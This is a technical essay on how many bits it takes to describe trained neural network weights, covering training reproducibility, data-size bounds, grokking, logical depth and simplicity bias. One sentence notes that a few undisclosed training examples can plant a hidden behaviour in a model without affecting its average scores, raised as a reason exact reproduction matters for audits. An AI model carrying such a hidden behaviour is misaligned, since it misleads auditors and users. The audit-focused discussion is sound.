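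Rhyner and colleagues trained an existing language model with eight billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, using one GPU and then four. With CertiSum, the losses matched at every step, and the final weights and optimizer states were identical. With the vendors' own software, the losses on AMD and NVIDIA differed from the beginning. The median difference was 0.75 percent on web text and 1.19 percent on code, with maximums of 13 and 20 percent. In another test, they changed the number of GPUs, or how the GPUs shared the work, every 40 steps, and CertiSum's results stayed the same.

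For the larger inputs, CertiSum made training steps 11.8 to 60.5 percent slower than the same low-precision training without exact sums. This slowdown is much smaller than OPEN-1B's, but the comparison between vendors covered only about 820,000 tokens per run, and OPEN-1B trained on nearly half a million times as many.

Adding integers also makes the order irrelevant, since integer addition does not round as long as the total fits. Zhu and colleagues add some partial sums as integers in reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another trains on it. They rearrange other computations so that each GPU produces complete outputs and nothing has to be added across GPUs. The two programs' results then match bit for bit, and each step takes 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as before.

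### How far a small perturbation moves the network

Training can amplify tiny rounding errors. To measure this amplification, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a small image classifier up to a chosen point, copied it, and slightly perturbed the weights of one copy. Both copies then continued training on the same data in the same order, with the same random numbers. At the end, the researchers moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured how far the loss rose along the way, which they call a barrier. A large barrier means that the copies have ended up in separate low-loss regions.

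Changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier. The same perturbations caused much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them just 0.5 percent of the way through training. Halfway through, only perturbations about a tenth the size of the initial weights had an effect. Lengthening the warm-up, the period when the update size gradually increases, reduced the early sensitivity, as did using a wider, shallower network, but the two together did not eliminate it.

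Two distant sets of weights might still compute the same function, because reordering the units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm to match the units of one copy to those of the other, but the barriers did not shrink. The algorithm may have missed a better match, but other measurements also suggest that the functions differ. The copies' internal responses to the same images diverged. Averaging the copies' outputs also gave more accurate predictions when these responses were less alike, whereas averaging two identical functions would not improve accuracy.

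Language models provide similar evidence. The two reruns by Chang and colleagues used the same hardware and software, but the resulting models agreed on which prompts to refuse barely more than models trained from different seeds did.

Controlling most sources of variation is not enough to reproduce a training run exactly. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) summarizes Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing even one bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) reviews evidence that different sources of nondeterminism have similar effects on results, and that removing nondeterminism from only one layer of the hardware and software does little to reduce the overall variation.

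### Describing a run that was not deterministic

If the order of additions varied in an uncontrolled way, D, A and s no longer determine w, and the description must include a record r of what happened:

K(w) ≤ K(D) + K(A) + K(s) + K(r) + a constant.

r does not have to contain a complete log of the order in which threads finished, which would be enormous. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explores whether a trainer can give an auditor additional information that removes the effects of the hardware. For a description of the weights, a list of corrections would be enough. The recipient repeats each step with some fixed arithmetic, then uses the list to correct the weights that differ from the original run. Errors do not build up because the next gradient is computed from the corrected weights.

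The length of the list depends on how many weights need correcting. The table assumes a run of OPEN-1B's size, with 1.61 billion weights and 80,957 steps, in which each wrong weight is off by one representable value. Each correction must specify the weight and whether to move it up or down. The fractions of wrong weights are hypothetical.

| Weights to correct per step | Bits per step | Bits for the whole run |
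|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 4,100 | 0.3 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 36,000 | 2.9 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 307,000 | 24.8 billion |

At one correction per 100,000 weights, the correction list is nearly as long as the 25.8-billion-bit weight file, and the recipient still needs the training data. Sending the weight file is therefore better if the only goal is a short description of w.

A better code might need a much shorter record, although no code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the outcomes, the same limit that applies to truly random training. The distance between two runs does not show how large that entropy is. Suppose a run is deterministic except that somebody changes one weight at one step. About 31 bits identify the weight, 17 identify the step and 16 give the new value. The final network may be far from the one the run would otherwise have produced, but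 these 64 extra bits are enough to describe it exactly. The record becomes long only if it must list many separate changes.

The alternative is to describe a similar network. Running the same data, code and seed with any fixed arithmetic gives some network w′, and the seed bound holds for w′ without a record. Engineers often mean this when they say they have reproduced a model. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained an Ai2 model on Google's own processors and matched the original on held-out measurements. w′ may serve as well as w for studying what a training procedure typically produces, but not for an audit, because a few undisclosed training examples can give a model a hidden behaviour without changing its average scores much.

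Since Kwok and colleagues found that sensitivity fades during training, one compromise might be to correct only the early steps. If one weight in a million needs correcting, the corrections for the first 0.5 percent of OPEN-1B's steps would take about 15 million bits, or less than two megabytes. The recipient would finish the run without corrections, and the resulting network might be in the same low-loss region as the original, though its weights would not be identical. This extrapolates from small image classifiers, and a language model might need corrections for much longer.

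## How large the data term is

The seed bound is useful only if it is lower than the bound from the weight file alone. If each of the N weights takes b bits, the weight file gives K(w) ≤ bN + a constant, ignoring a few dozen bits needed to encode the file's length.

The seed bound is lower when K(D) + K(A) + K(s) is less than bN. The seed and code of a large model are tiny next to its weights, so in practice the seed bound is lower only if the training data compress to fewer than about bN bits. If the data consist of T tokens that compress to r bits each, the condition is T/N < b/r. With 16-bit weights and 3 bits per token, the two bounds are equal at about 5.3 tokens per weight.

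### Large language models

Most language models train on far more text than that. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 tokens per weight as the standard recipe for a fixed computing budget. At 3 bits per token, the data take 60 bits per weight, while storing the weights directly takes 16 bits each. Qiu and colleagues found the same on a small scale when they trained networks with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens each. The compressed data took up more space than the weights, even with each weight stored at 32 bits.

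Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. Kim and colleagues put current practice at up to 2,000 tokens, or 6,000 bits of data, per weight.

For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the weights take 16 gigabytes and the data about 5.6 terabytes, 350 times as much. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, make a similar comparison for a model of this size, with 32 gigabytes of weights (at 32 bits each) and about 7 terabytes of data. Their data figure equals 3.7 bits per token, which only makes sense for compressed text. Without compression, a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, and 15 trillion of them take 32 terabytes.

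The rate of 3 bits per token is realistic, if slightly low for some text. *Apertus* (2025) documents two open models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. In trial runs on 100 billion tokens of the same mixture, a standard model with 1.5 billion weights reached a training loss of 2.037 nats, or 2.9 bits per token, and an improved one with 3 billion weights reached 1.843 nats, or 2.7 bits. The rate depends on the text and the vocabulary as well as the model. A model the size of OLMo 2 7B, trained on that model's data with the Apertus recipe, was at about 3.6 bits after 20,000 steps. OPEN-1B finished at 3.7 bits on held-out text, and at that rate its 400 billion tokens would take up 186 gigabytes.

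The table uses 3 bits per token and 16 bits per weight. The figures for the two DeepSeek models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) and cover only pretraining.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Tokens per weight | Size of data | Size of weights | Data ÷ weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 | 12.4 TB | 3.2 TB | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 12 TB | 568 GB | 21 |
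| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 5.6 TB | 140 GB | 40 |
| OPEN-1B | 1.61 billion | 400 billion | 248 | 150 GB | 3.2 GB | 47 |
| Apertus 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 5.6 TB | 16 GB | 350 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes closest to the crossover, but the table makes it look closer than it is. DeepSeek stores most of the weights in the model's expert subnetworks at 4 bits each. If every weight took 4 bits, the file would shrink to 0.8 terabytes and the data would be more than 15 times as large as the file. Storing weights at lower precision always increases this ratio, because it reduces bN and doesn't change the data term.

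All these rates assume that the recipient already has a trained model to decompress the text. The description can't include the final model, because it would then contain w and could not be shorter than the weight file. It needs a compressor that does not depend on w, such as Bellard's NNCP. NNCP compresses Wikipedia text to about 0.85 bits per byte, or 3.4 bits per token if a token averages four bytes.

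The true K(D) may be lower than any of these figures. For example, Donaghy and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates that appear in both of OPEN-1B's web collections. A model that reads one window of 4,096 tokens at a time has to encode the second copy almost from scratch, whereas a better compressor could refer back to the first. But for the seed bound to be the tighter one for Apertus 8B, the whole corpus would have to compress to one bit for every 117 tokens. Nobody can prove a lower bound on K that rules this out, but no known compressor comes close to that ratio.

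### When the same data are used many times

The result reverses if a large model trains on little text. D contains the data in the order used, including repetitions, but a program can produce the repetitions with a loop and the seeded shuffle. T therefore counts only distinct tokens, however many times the run goes through them.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.4 billion weights on 100 million distinct tokens. The largest model's weights take 2.8 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The uncompressed text takes about 210 megabytes at 17 bits per token, so the seed bound is about 1.2 bits per weight plus the code. The model's loss on new text was about 3.3 nats, or 4.8 bits, per token. Compressed at that rate, the data would take 60 megabytes.

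Training several networks on the same data widens the gap between the size of their raw weights and the size of their description by seed, data and code. Kim and colleagues trained several networks on the same 200 million tokens, each with a different seed, and averaged their predictions. Each additional network of 300 million weights adds 600 megabytes to raw storage but at most 64 bits to the description.

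These small experiments were meant to prepare for a shortage of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3 percent, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. If developers respond by training larger models with more passes over the same text, there will be fewer distinct tokens per weight, and large models will move back toward the crossover.

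### A small image data set

The data and the weights are closer in size for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three one-byte colour values per pixel, or 3,072 bytes, so the set takes 154 megabytes. The labels add only 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. Blier and Ollivier list a classifier with 92.9 percent accuracy whose weights, at 32 bits each, take a little over 428 million bits, or about 54 megabytes.

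The uncompressed data are therefore about three times as large as the weights. For the seed bound to be smaller than the weights, the images would have to compress from eight bits per colour value to about 2.8. Ordinary lossless formats such as PNG don't compress small photographs that much. A neural compressor might, but the description would have to include its weights or whatever is needed to train it. Making the network larger is an easier way to reverse the result. At 32 bits each, 40 million weights take 160 megabytes, more than the uncompressed images.

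Better storage methods, by contrast, reduce the space the weights take up. Blier and Ollivier also list a compressed network that takes a little over 14 million bits, less than two megabytes, and still classifies 93.3 percent of the test images correctly. But such methods usually change the weights, so the smaller file describes the compressed network, not the original.

Anyone can download CIFAR-10, so it may be more natural to assume that the recipient has the images. Blier and Ollivier make this assumption and count only the labels. Describing the weights then takes at most 166,000 bits plus the code and seed, and the code may well be longer than the labels. The data term is thus 21 kilobytes if the recipient already has the images and 154 megabytes otherwise.

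### Data that a program can generate

A huge data set has a small data term if a short program generated it. Finzi and colleagues discuss training data from Conway's Game of Life, in which rules determine how a grid of cells changes at each step. The rules take a few lines of code, and a seed can supply the starting grids, so a terabyte of such grids adds only a few kilobytes to the seed bound.

Data that look like pure noise can also have a short description. To find out how much networks could memorize, Morris and colleagues trained them on uniformly random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. If the tokens came from a pseudorandom generator with a recorded seed, a network that has memorized millions of bits of them can still be described in a few kilobytes plus the training code.

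Text generated by another language model is an intermediate case. If the sampling is deterministic, the data term is at most the combined size of that model's weights, the prompts, the sampling code and a seed. For 15 trillion tokens written by a model with 8 billion weights, the data term would be about 16 gigabytes plus the prompts, instead of 5.6 terabytes. If a new model trained on that text also had 8 billion weights, its weight file would be about the same size as the description by seed, data and code. If it had fewer, the weight file would be the shorter description.

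Self-play like AlphaZero's needs no data term, however many games the program plays. In reinforcement learning for language models, the answers that the model generates and then trains on also take no bits if the run is deterministic, because a rerun generates them again. The problems and the means of scoring the answers do take bits. So does anything that enters from outside during training, such as human ratings or web pages, because the program can't regenerate it.

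### Fine-tuning from known weights

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model instead of training a new one. If the recipient already has the pretrained weights, called base here, the description needs to cover only the adaptation. Let F be the fine-tuning data, and let A and s be the code and seed of the fine-tuning run. A program that takes base as its input can rebuild F, run A on it and print the result, so

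K(w|base) ≤ K(F) + K(A) + K(s) + a constant.

The program can also use the base model to decompress F, which makes the data term K(F|base). Unlike using the final model, this isn't circular, because the program doesn't have to describe the base model.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured the length of such programs to test the idea that a language model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that later training only brings it out. Some of their programs contain compressed training examples, decompress them with the model, and then train the model on them. Others contain a small set of additional weights, or only a prompt. A program's length includes its Python script and any compressed data or weights it contains, but not Python's libraries, which count as part of the machine.

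They applied these methods to models with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights. The tasks included mathematics, translation and following instructions, and programs of only 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of them. At 16 bits per weight, the models would take between 6 and 64 gigabytes.

The programs can be so short because the training data can take up little space. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on 1,000 examples made a pretrained model good at following instructions. If the examples average 500 tokens and each token takes 3 bits, the whole set would take roughly 190 kilobytes. People usually save space by training and storing a small adapter, which typically has less than one percent as many weights as the model. For a model with 8 billion weights, an adapter with one percent as many takes 160 megabytes, more than 800 times as much as the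 examples.

Some later training needs a longer description. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Kim and colleagues used a mathematics data set of 73 billion tokens for continued pretraining. At 3 bits per token, this comes to 27 gigabytes, more than 13 billion weights take up at 16 bits each.

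A small K(w|base) means the fine-tuned model takes few bits to describe once the base model is given. It doesn't make the fine-tuned model simple, because the full description still has to include the base model: K(w) ≤ K(base) + K(w|base) + a constant.

### Why a large data term does not make the weights complex

The seed bound is an upper limit on K(w), so K(w) can be small even when K(D) is large. The weights of a typical language model are too small to hold most of the data's bits. In the example with 8 billion weights, w has at most 128 billion bits, while the compressed data have 45 trillion. Because information is symmetric, the weights cannot contain more information about the data than their own complexity. If the data can't be compressed further, at least 99.7 percent of their information is missing from the weights. Morris and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for entropy.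 They measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight, which would make the missing share even larger.

The share that reaches the weights could be anywhere from that limit down to zero. If someone runs the training code on all 15 trillion tokens but sets the update size to zero, the final weights are the same as the initial ones, and the code and seed are enough to describe them. With an ordinary update size, K(w) might be billions of bits. The seed bound is almost the same for both runs because they differ in only one setting. It includes the full length of D in each case, regardless of what the update rule did with the data.

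Trained weights also leave out much of the information in their training data. Qiu and colleagues compared networks that were each trained once on 5 billion tokens of a different kind of data. Uniformly random strings are the hardest data to compress without their seed, but the networks trained on them learned very little. Qiu and colleagues could show this because their coding method spends no bits on specifying the exact training data. Text gave the largest compressed models.

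In a full-scale run, Apertus left 2 percent of the tokens out of the loss to discourage its models from memorizing passages word for word, so the models never trained to predict those tokens. At 3 bits each, these tokens, about 300 billion in all, take up 112 gigabytes, seven times the size of the 8-billion-weight model. They still affected training as context for later tokens, so an exact rerun needs all of them.

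Qiu and colleagues point out that a network's weights may gradually lose information from early in training as the network trains on new data. A description that replays the run must still include the early data, even if nothing specific to them remains in the final weights.

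## Why a short description of the run does not show a simple network

The seed bound is the sum of the lengths of the data, the code and the seed, none of which depends on what the network learned. A training run produces thousands of intermediate networks, and the bound is nearly the same for all of them because the programs that produce them differ only in the step number at which they stop. An early network that memorized its training examples would have nearly the same bound as a later one that learned the rule behind them.

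With a real corpus, the data term is so large that the bound would be useless anyway. The problem is easier to see when a short program generates the data and the whole description is only a few kilobytes.

### A network that memorizes first and generalizes later

Addition modulo 113 is ordinary addition that starts again from 0 on reaching 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this addition, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (about 3,830). Training lasted 40,000 epochs, each a single update computed from all the training pairs. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs was poor at first and rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

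The matrices of the one-layer transformer contain about 226,700 weights in total, or 0.9 megabytes at 32 bits each. If PyTorch counts as part of the machine, a description by seed, data and code should take only a few kilobytes, plus 16 bits to specify one of the 40,000 epochs. One line of Python lists all the pairs with their answers, a seeded shuffle picks the training pairs, and the rest of the script defines the transformer and the update rule.

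Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network adds. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the cosine and sine of wa, where w = 2πk/113, which amounts to a position on a circle. It then combines the positions of a and b using the identity

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

and the corresponding one for the sine. Each possible answer c gets a score proportional to cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. The network adds up these scores for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), because a single frequency barely separates some answers. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99.

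To check this account, the researchers kept only the components of the network's outputs at these five frequencies, and the loss fell by 70 percent. Removing any one of the five raised the loss substantially.

They also tracked the five frequencies through training. Until about epoch 1,400, the network fitted the training pairs without using them. From then until epoch 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its loss on new pairs hardly changed. By epoch 14,000, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, had removed most of the remaining memorized solution, and the loss on new pairs had dropped sharply.

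The network at epoch 1,400 is therefore mostly a lookup table, the one at epoch 14,000 computes a rule, and those in between mix the two. The same few kilobytes describe any of them, and also the random weights at epoch 0. Since K(w) lies between zero and this upper bound, the true complexities of the networks at epochs 1,400 and 14,000 also differ by at most a few kilobytes.

The length of the description can also fail to distinguish separate runs. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never generalized without weight decay or some other form of regularization. Turning weight decay off changes a 1 to a 0 in the script, which stays the same length, but the final network memorizes its training data instead of generalizing.

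In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations. A sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1.0 separated the configurations that showed grokking from those that did not. Doubling the training data made generalization begin about four times sooner, while doubling the network's width made it begin only 1.2 times sooner. A program that lists all 384 configurations needs nine bits to pick one, so the same bound on description length covers every final network, whether or not it showed grokking.

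### Random labels from a seed

Suppose we keep the 3,830 training pairs but replace each answer with a random number from 0 to 112. With no rule to find, a network can fit the answers only by memorizing them. If the numbers came from coin flips, writing them down takes about 26,100 bits. A network that reproduces them all must be nearly that complex, because the answers can be computed from its weights, the architecture and the list of pairs.

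If a seeded generator produced the random labels, the script calls the generator instead of adding a and b. Its length hardly changes, so a few kilobytes can describe a network that memorized noise as well as one that learned addition. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) write in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that a network memorizing random labels "must have high complexity". For Kolmogorov complexity, this is true if the labels come from coin flips, but not if they are generated from a short seed.

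Yet networks trained on the two kinds of labels should look alike in every practical measurement, such as how quickly they memorize the labels or how large their weights become. If training went noticeably differently on the generator's output, training would be a fast test for telling that output from coin flips, and a good generator passes all such tests. Finzi and colleagues make the same argument about quicksort, a sorting algorithm that must run nearly as fast with pseudorandom numbers as with truly random ones.

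### Whether a short description guarantees generalization

Learning theory does link short descriptions to accuracy on new examples, which might seem to contradict the modular addition case. DeMoss and colleagues use a guarantee of this form:

test error ≤ training error + √((K(h) + 2 log K(h) + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here h is the trained network, n is the number of training examples, and the inequality holds with probability 1 − δ over the random choice of examples. For a three-kilobyte description and 3,830 pairs, the square root is about 1.5 (with the bits converted to nats). An error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the inequality does not limit it. The inequality cannot give a useful limit here because the same description also covers the checkpoint at epoch 1,400.

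The guarantee requires a truly random choice of training examples, and a 64-bit seed doesn't supply enough randomness. If coin flips choose 30 percent of the pairs, recording the choice takes about 2.9 bits per chosen pair. That alone keeps the square root just above 1, however many pairs there are. If we counted only the script, the square root would seem to shrink toward zero with a much larger modulus, even for a network that had only memorized, because there would be more pairs but the script would stay the same length.

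Natural data have the same effect on a larger scale. Describing a CIFAR-10 photograph takes thousands of bits, so each new example adds that much to the seed bound, and collecting more photographs never makes the guarantee useful.

### Counting the running time

K also doesn't depend on how long a program runs. AlphaZero's training took thousands of hours of computation on specialized chips, and only the trained network plays well, but its K is barely higher than the untrained network's.

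The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure, Kt, that counts time as well as length. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, define it as

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log<sub>2</sub> t,

where p is a program that prints x in t steps, |p| is its length in bits, and the logarithm is rounded up.

The logarithm makes sense if one thinks of searching for the program. In a blog post, Piepenbrock (2020) describes a search that, in phase i, runs each program of length l for 2<sup>i</sup> × 2<sup>−l</sup> steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's running time. A program of l bits that needs t steps therefore finishes in phase l + log<sub>2</sub> t, and Kt(x) is roughly the number of the phase in which a program first prints x. Piepenbrock reports that researchers used a similar search to find programs that write the weights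 of a very small network with a single linear layer.

Kt differs greatly from K only if the running time is astronomical. Lu and Oliveira give the example of finding a prime number with n binary digits. The fastest known deterministic method takes about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps. A program that finds a prime this way needs only enough bits to write down n, but its running time adds about n/2 bits to Kt, or about 500 bits for a prime with 1,000 binary digits.

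Training runs are much shorter than that. The table uses the common estimate that training takes about six operations per weight per token, which Finzi and colleagues also use.

| Computation | Operations | Bits added by running time |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, to epoch 1,400 | 2.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 44.3 |
| Modular addition, to epoch 14,000 | 2.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 47.6 |
| OPEN-1B | 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 71.7 |
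| A run about 26,000 times as large | 10<sup>26</sup> | 86.4 |

Even 10<sup>26</sup> operations add only about 86 bits, less than the storage for six 16-bit weights. The choice of machine matters even less. Lu and Oliveira note that simulating one machine on another may multiply the running time t by a factor on the order of log t, which adds six or seven bits for a run this long.

In the modular addition run, Kt does separate the two checkpoints, but it gives the higher bound to the network that computes the rule, which is the opposite of what we would expect if simpler networks generalized better. The bound is 3.3 bits higher because reaching epoch 14,000 takes ten times as long as reaching epoch 1,400.

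A strict time limit has a larger effect. Suppose a program counts as a description only if it finishes within a fixed number of steps, which is enough to print a weight file but not to train the network. The training run is then excluded, and the shortest known description is the weight file or a compressed version of it. AlphaZero's weights could count as megabytes of information under such a limit, but would shrink back to kilobytes if the limit allowed time for training.

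Imposing a time limit also changes the theory. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, write that classical Kolmogorov complexity is "not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning", and that its time-bounded versions lack some of its central properties, including symmetry of information. So we can't in general carry over the earlier conclusion that the weights contain as much information about the data as the data contain about the weights.

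A time limit does not make seeded noise complex either. The generator is both short and fast, so its output remains simple under both Kt and time-bounded K, as Finzi and colleagues point out. Their own measure, epiplexity, is defined differently.

### Logical depth

Charles Bennett introduced logical depth in 1988 to measure the time it takes to produce an object from a short program, separately from the program's length. An object is deep if every program that produces it and is close to the shortest in length takes a long time to run. A string of coin flips is shallow because its shortest program is essentially a copy of it, and copying is fast. A long string of 1s is also shallow. Vitányi (2019), in *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines*, gives a book on number theory as an example of a deep object. Its complexity is very low because all its theorems follow from a few definitions,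 but deriving them takes a long time.

One version of the definition takes the depth of x, with a margin of b bits, to be the fewest steps in which a program of at most K(x) + b bits prints x. The margin is necessary because a slightly longer program may be far faster. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts that Bennett first used the running time of the single shortest program, then considered all programs within a given number of bits of it. Vitányi shows that even with a margin, allowing one more bit reduces the depth of some strings enormously, and that the largest such reduction for strings of n bits grows faster than any computable function of n.

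AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, meaning that no short description produces them quickly. Copying the weight file is quick, but the file is megabytes longer than the training code and seed, and nobody knows of a description that is both short and fast. Depth therefore gives a definite sense in which training added something.

In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett imagines an Earth in which pseudorandom choices replace every chance event in its history. The complex objects on this Earth would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as those on ours. Recording a training run's seed similarly makes the description of the trained weights much shorter without making the weights much faster to produce.

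Depth also distinguishes some cases that the seed bound misses. If the update size is zero, the final weights are shallow however long the program ran, because they are the same as the random initial weights, which are quick to generate. But depth measures computation regardless of its purpose, so a network trained for a month to memorize seeded noise might be as deep as one trained for a month to play chess. Depth is also hard to establish. Bennett notes that proving an object deep can take exponential effort, and that no proof can show an object is shallow.

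### Whether such a network is really simple

The definition of K makes every network with a short script simple, including the one that memorized seeded labels. There is a serious case for accepting this. Bennett treats the shortest program for an object as its most plausible explanation, and a program that could be s bits shorter as resting on s bits of ad hoc assumptions. If someone found a 0.9-megabyte weight file and a three-kilobyte script that prints it exactly, the script would almost certainly be the correct explanation of where the file came from. Seeded labels also have a real pattern, since anyone with the generator and the seed can predict the next label.

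However, the trained network can't predict it. The script is a simple explanation of the weights, but the function they compute may not be a simple explanation of the labels. Claims that networks generalize because they are simple depend on the function being simple, and a short description of how the weights were produced doesn't show that. Bennett doesn't rely on K alone either. He proposed depth because he considers K a poor measure of organization, since it is highest for coin flips.

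Finzi and colleagues argue that the amount of information in an object depends on how much computation the observer can do, so the AlphaZero algorithm and the result of running it are different things for anyone who cannot repeat the run. One of their experiments uses cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. The simplest kind has 256 possible rules, so eight bits specify one. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps from its starting state. With rule 15, the models quickly reached their best loss. With rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training. With rule 30, they made no progress, although the starting state fully determines the answer under all three rules. The three data sets have equally short programs, but the models could learn very different amounts from them.

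A drawback of this approach is that the answer changes with the observer. Limiting the observer's computing time also helps only when training takes a long time, as it did for AlphaZero. The whole modular addition run takes about a minute at 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, which is modest for a modern graphics processor. Even an observer with little compute can therefore use the short script for both the memorizing and the generalizing network, so a time limit does not distinguish them.

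The code and data used to train a network give a compact account of how it came about, but they don't explain what the trained network does. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students readily understand such code. They consider the code and data more useful than the weights for building and changing such systems. But even when researchers can inspect all of the trained network's millions of weights, they still cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

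Lillicrap and Kording expect that most interesting networks have no compact explanation, because most of the information in their weights comes from a complicated world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, but these facts don't follow from any general principle. Lillicrap and Kording cite work on shrinking image classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, which had not easily shrunk them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. They also contrast tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough to never lose, with Go, where unbeatable play would need more rules than anyone can count.

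Go is an awkward example for a claim about compressibility, because a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. K of perfect play is therefore small, even though no computer could finish the search. The claim makes sense only for rules that a player can apply quickly, and Lillicrap and Kording do refer to the "instantaneous valuation of a position". Like Finzi and colleagues, they need a limit on computation, although they do not formalize one.

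A trained network sometimes does have a compact explanation. For a network trained on modular addition, five frequencies and a few trigonometric identities account for nearly everything it does after training. Nanda and colleagues couldn't read this off the training script and had to work it out from the weights and outputs. They caution that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this one task.

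### Comparing networks that fit the same data

Researchers often argue that neural networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that training tends to find simple functions. A short training script is not evidence for this, because the same script can produce both simple and complicated ones. To test the claim, researchers need at least two candidate networks that fit the same training data and a measure of complexity that gives them different values.

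*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares the candidates by the length of a two-part code for the labels. The description of the model has a fixed length, while the description of the labels with the model's help grows with the number of examples. Suppose a crude model takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, and a better one takes 5,000 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per label. The crude model gives the shorter total code up to 10,000 examples and the better one does after that, so a learner with this kind of simplicity bias should switch at about that point.

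Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, and it could use the digit's shape, its colour or a small watermark. Colour was simple to use but unreliable. The watermarks could be highly predictive, but using them meant memorizing many patterns. As the amount of training data grew, the networks switched between features in the predicted order. With little data, the preference for simplicity favoured colour over shape, and a network that relies on colour fails when the link between colour and label changes. With more data, the same preference could keep the network from relying on watermarks, which would fail in the same way.

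The seed bound could not replace the model's description length in this comparison. It would be the same for every network the run passes through, so the total would be lowest for whichever network fitted the labels best, even if that network had only memorized them.

A measure that separates such networks has to depend on the weights or on the function they compute. The size of the weights is one candidate. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) constructs a program from a network by removing neurons whose incoming weights are all zero and listing the positions and values of the remaining weights. If the weights are small overall, few can be nonzero at a given precision, so the program is short. In the modular addition run, the sum of squared weights fell sharply as the memorized solution disappeared.

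DeMoss and colleagues argue that the size of the weights is not enough to show whether a network is simple, because a network can store detail in the fine digits of small weights. They trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113 and measured how far each checkpoint could be compressed. Their method keeps only the strongest patterns in each weight matrix, rounds the numbers, and compresses the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. It searches for the smallest file that still produces a network whose loss differs from the original's by less than a chosen amount.

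This compressed size rose during memorization in the regularized networks and fell as they began to generalize. It stayed high in the unregularized networks, which never generalized.

The result depended on how well the weights were compressed. Applying bzip2 to the unmodified weights gave an almost flat line, because leftover noise from the random initial weights and from training made up most of the file. Rounding alone gave files about twice as large as the full method did, and did not show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction with ordinary weight decay. The main results also allow the loss to change by up to 1 nat, which for a network with near-zero loss can reduce the typical probability of the correct answer from nearly 100 percent to 37 percent. However, the rise and fall also appeared with other limits.

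The full method produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than simpler approaches did. If those approaches leave the file near its original 0.9 megabytes, the compressed network is 20 to 30 kilobytes, several times the size of the training script. The script therefore gives a better upper bound on K(w), even though only the compressed network's size changes when the network stops memorizing and starts to add.

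## Coding the data with the model as it trains

A description by seed, data and code has to contain the training data in compressed form. The compressor can use the intermediate networks from the training run, but it can't depend on the final weights w. A prequential code (short for "predictive sequential") encodes each batch of data with the network trained on all the earlier batches. The receiver ends up with both the data D and the weights w.

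### The code step by step

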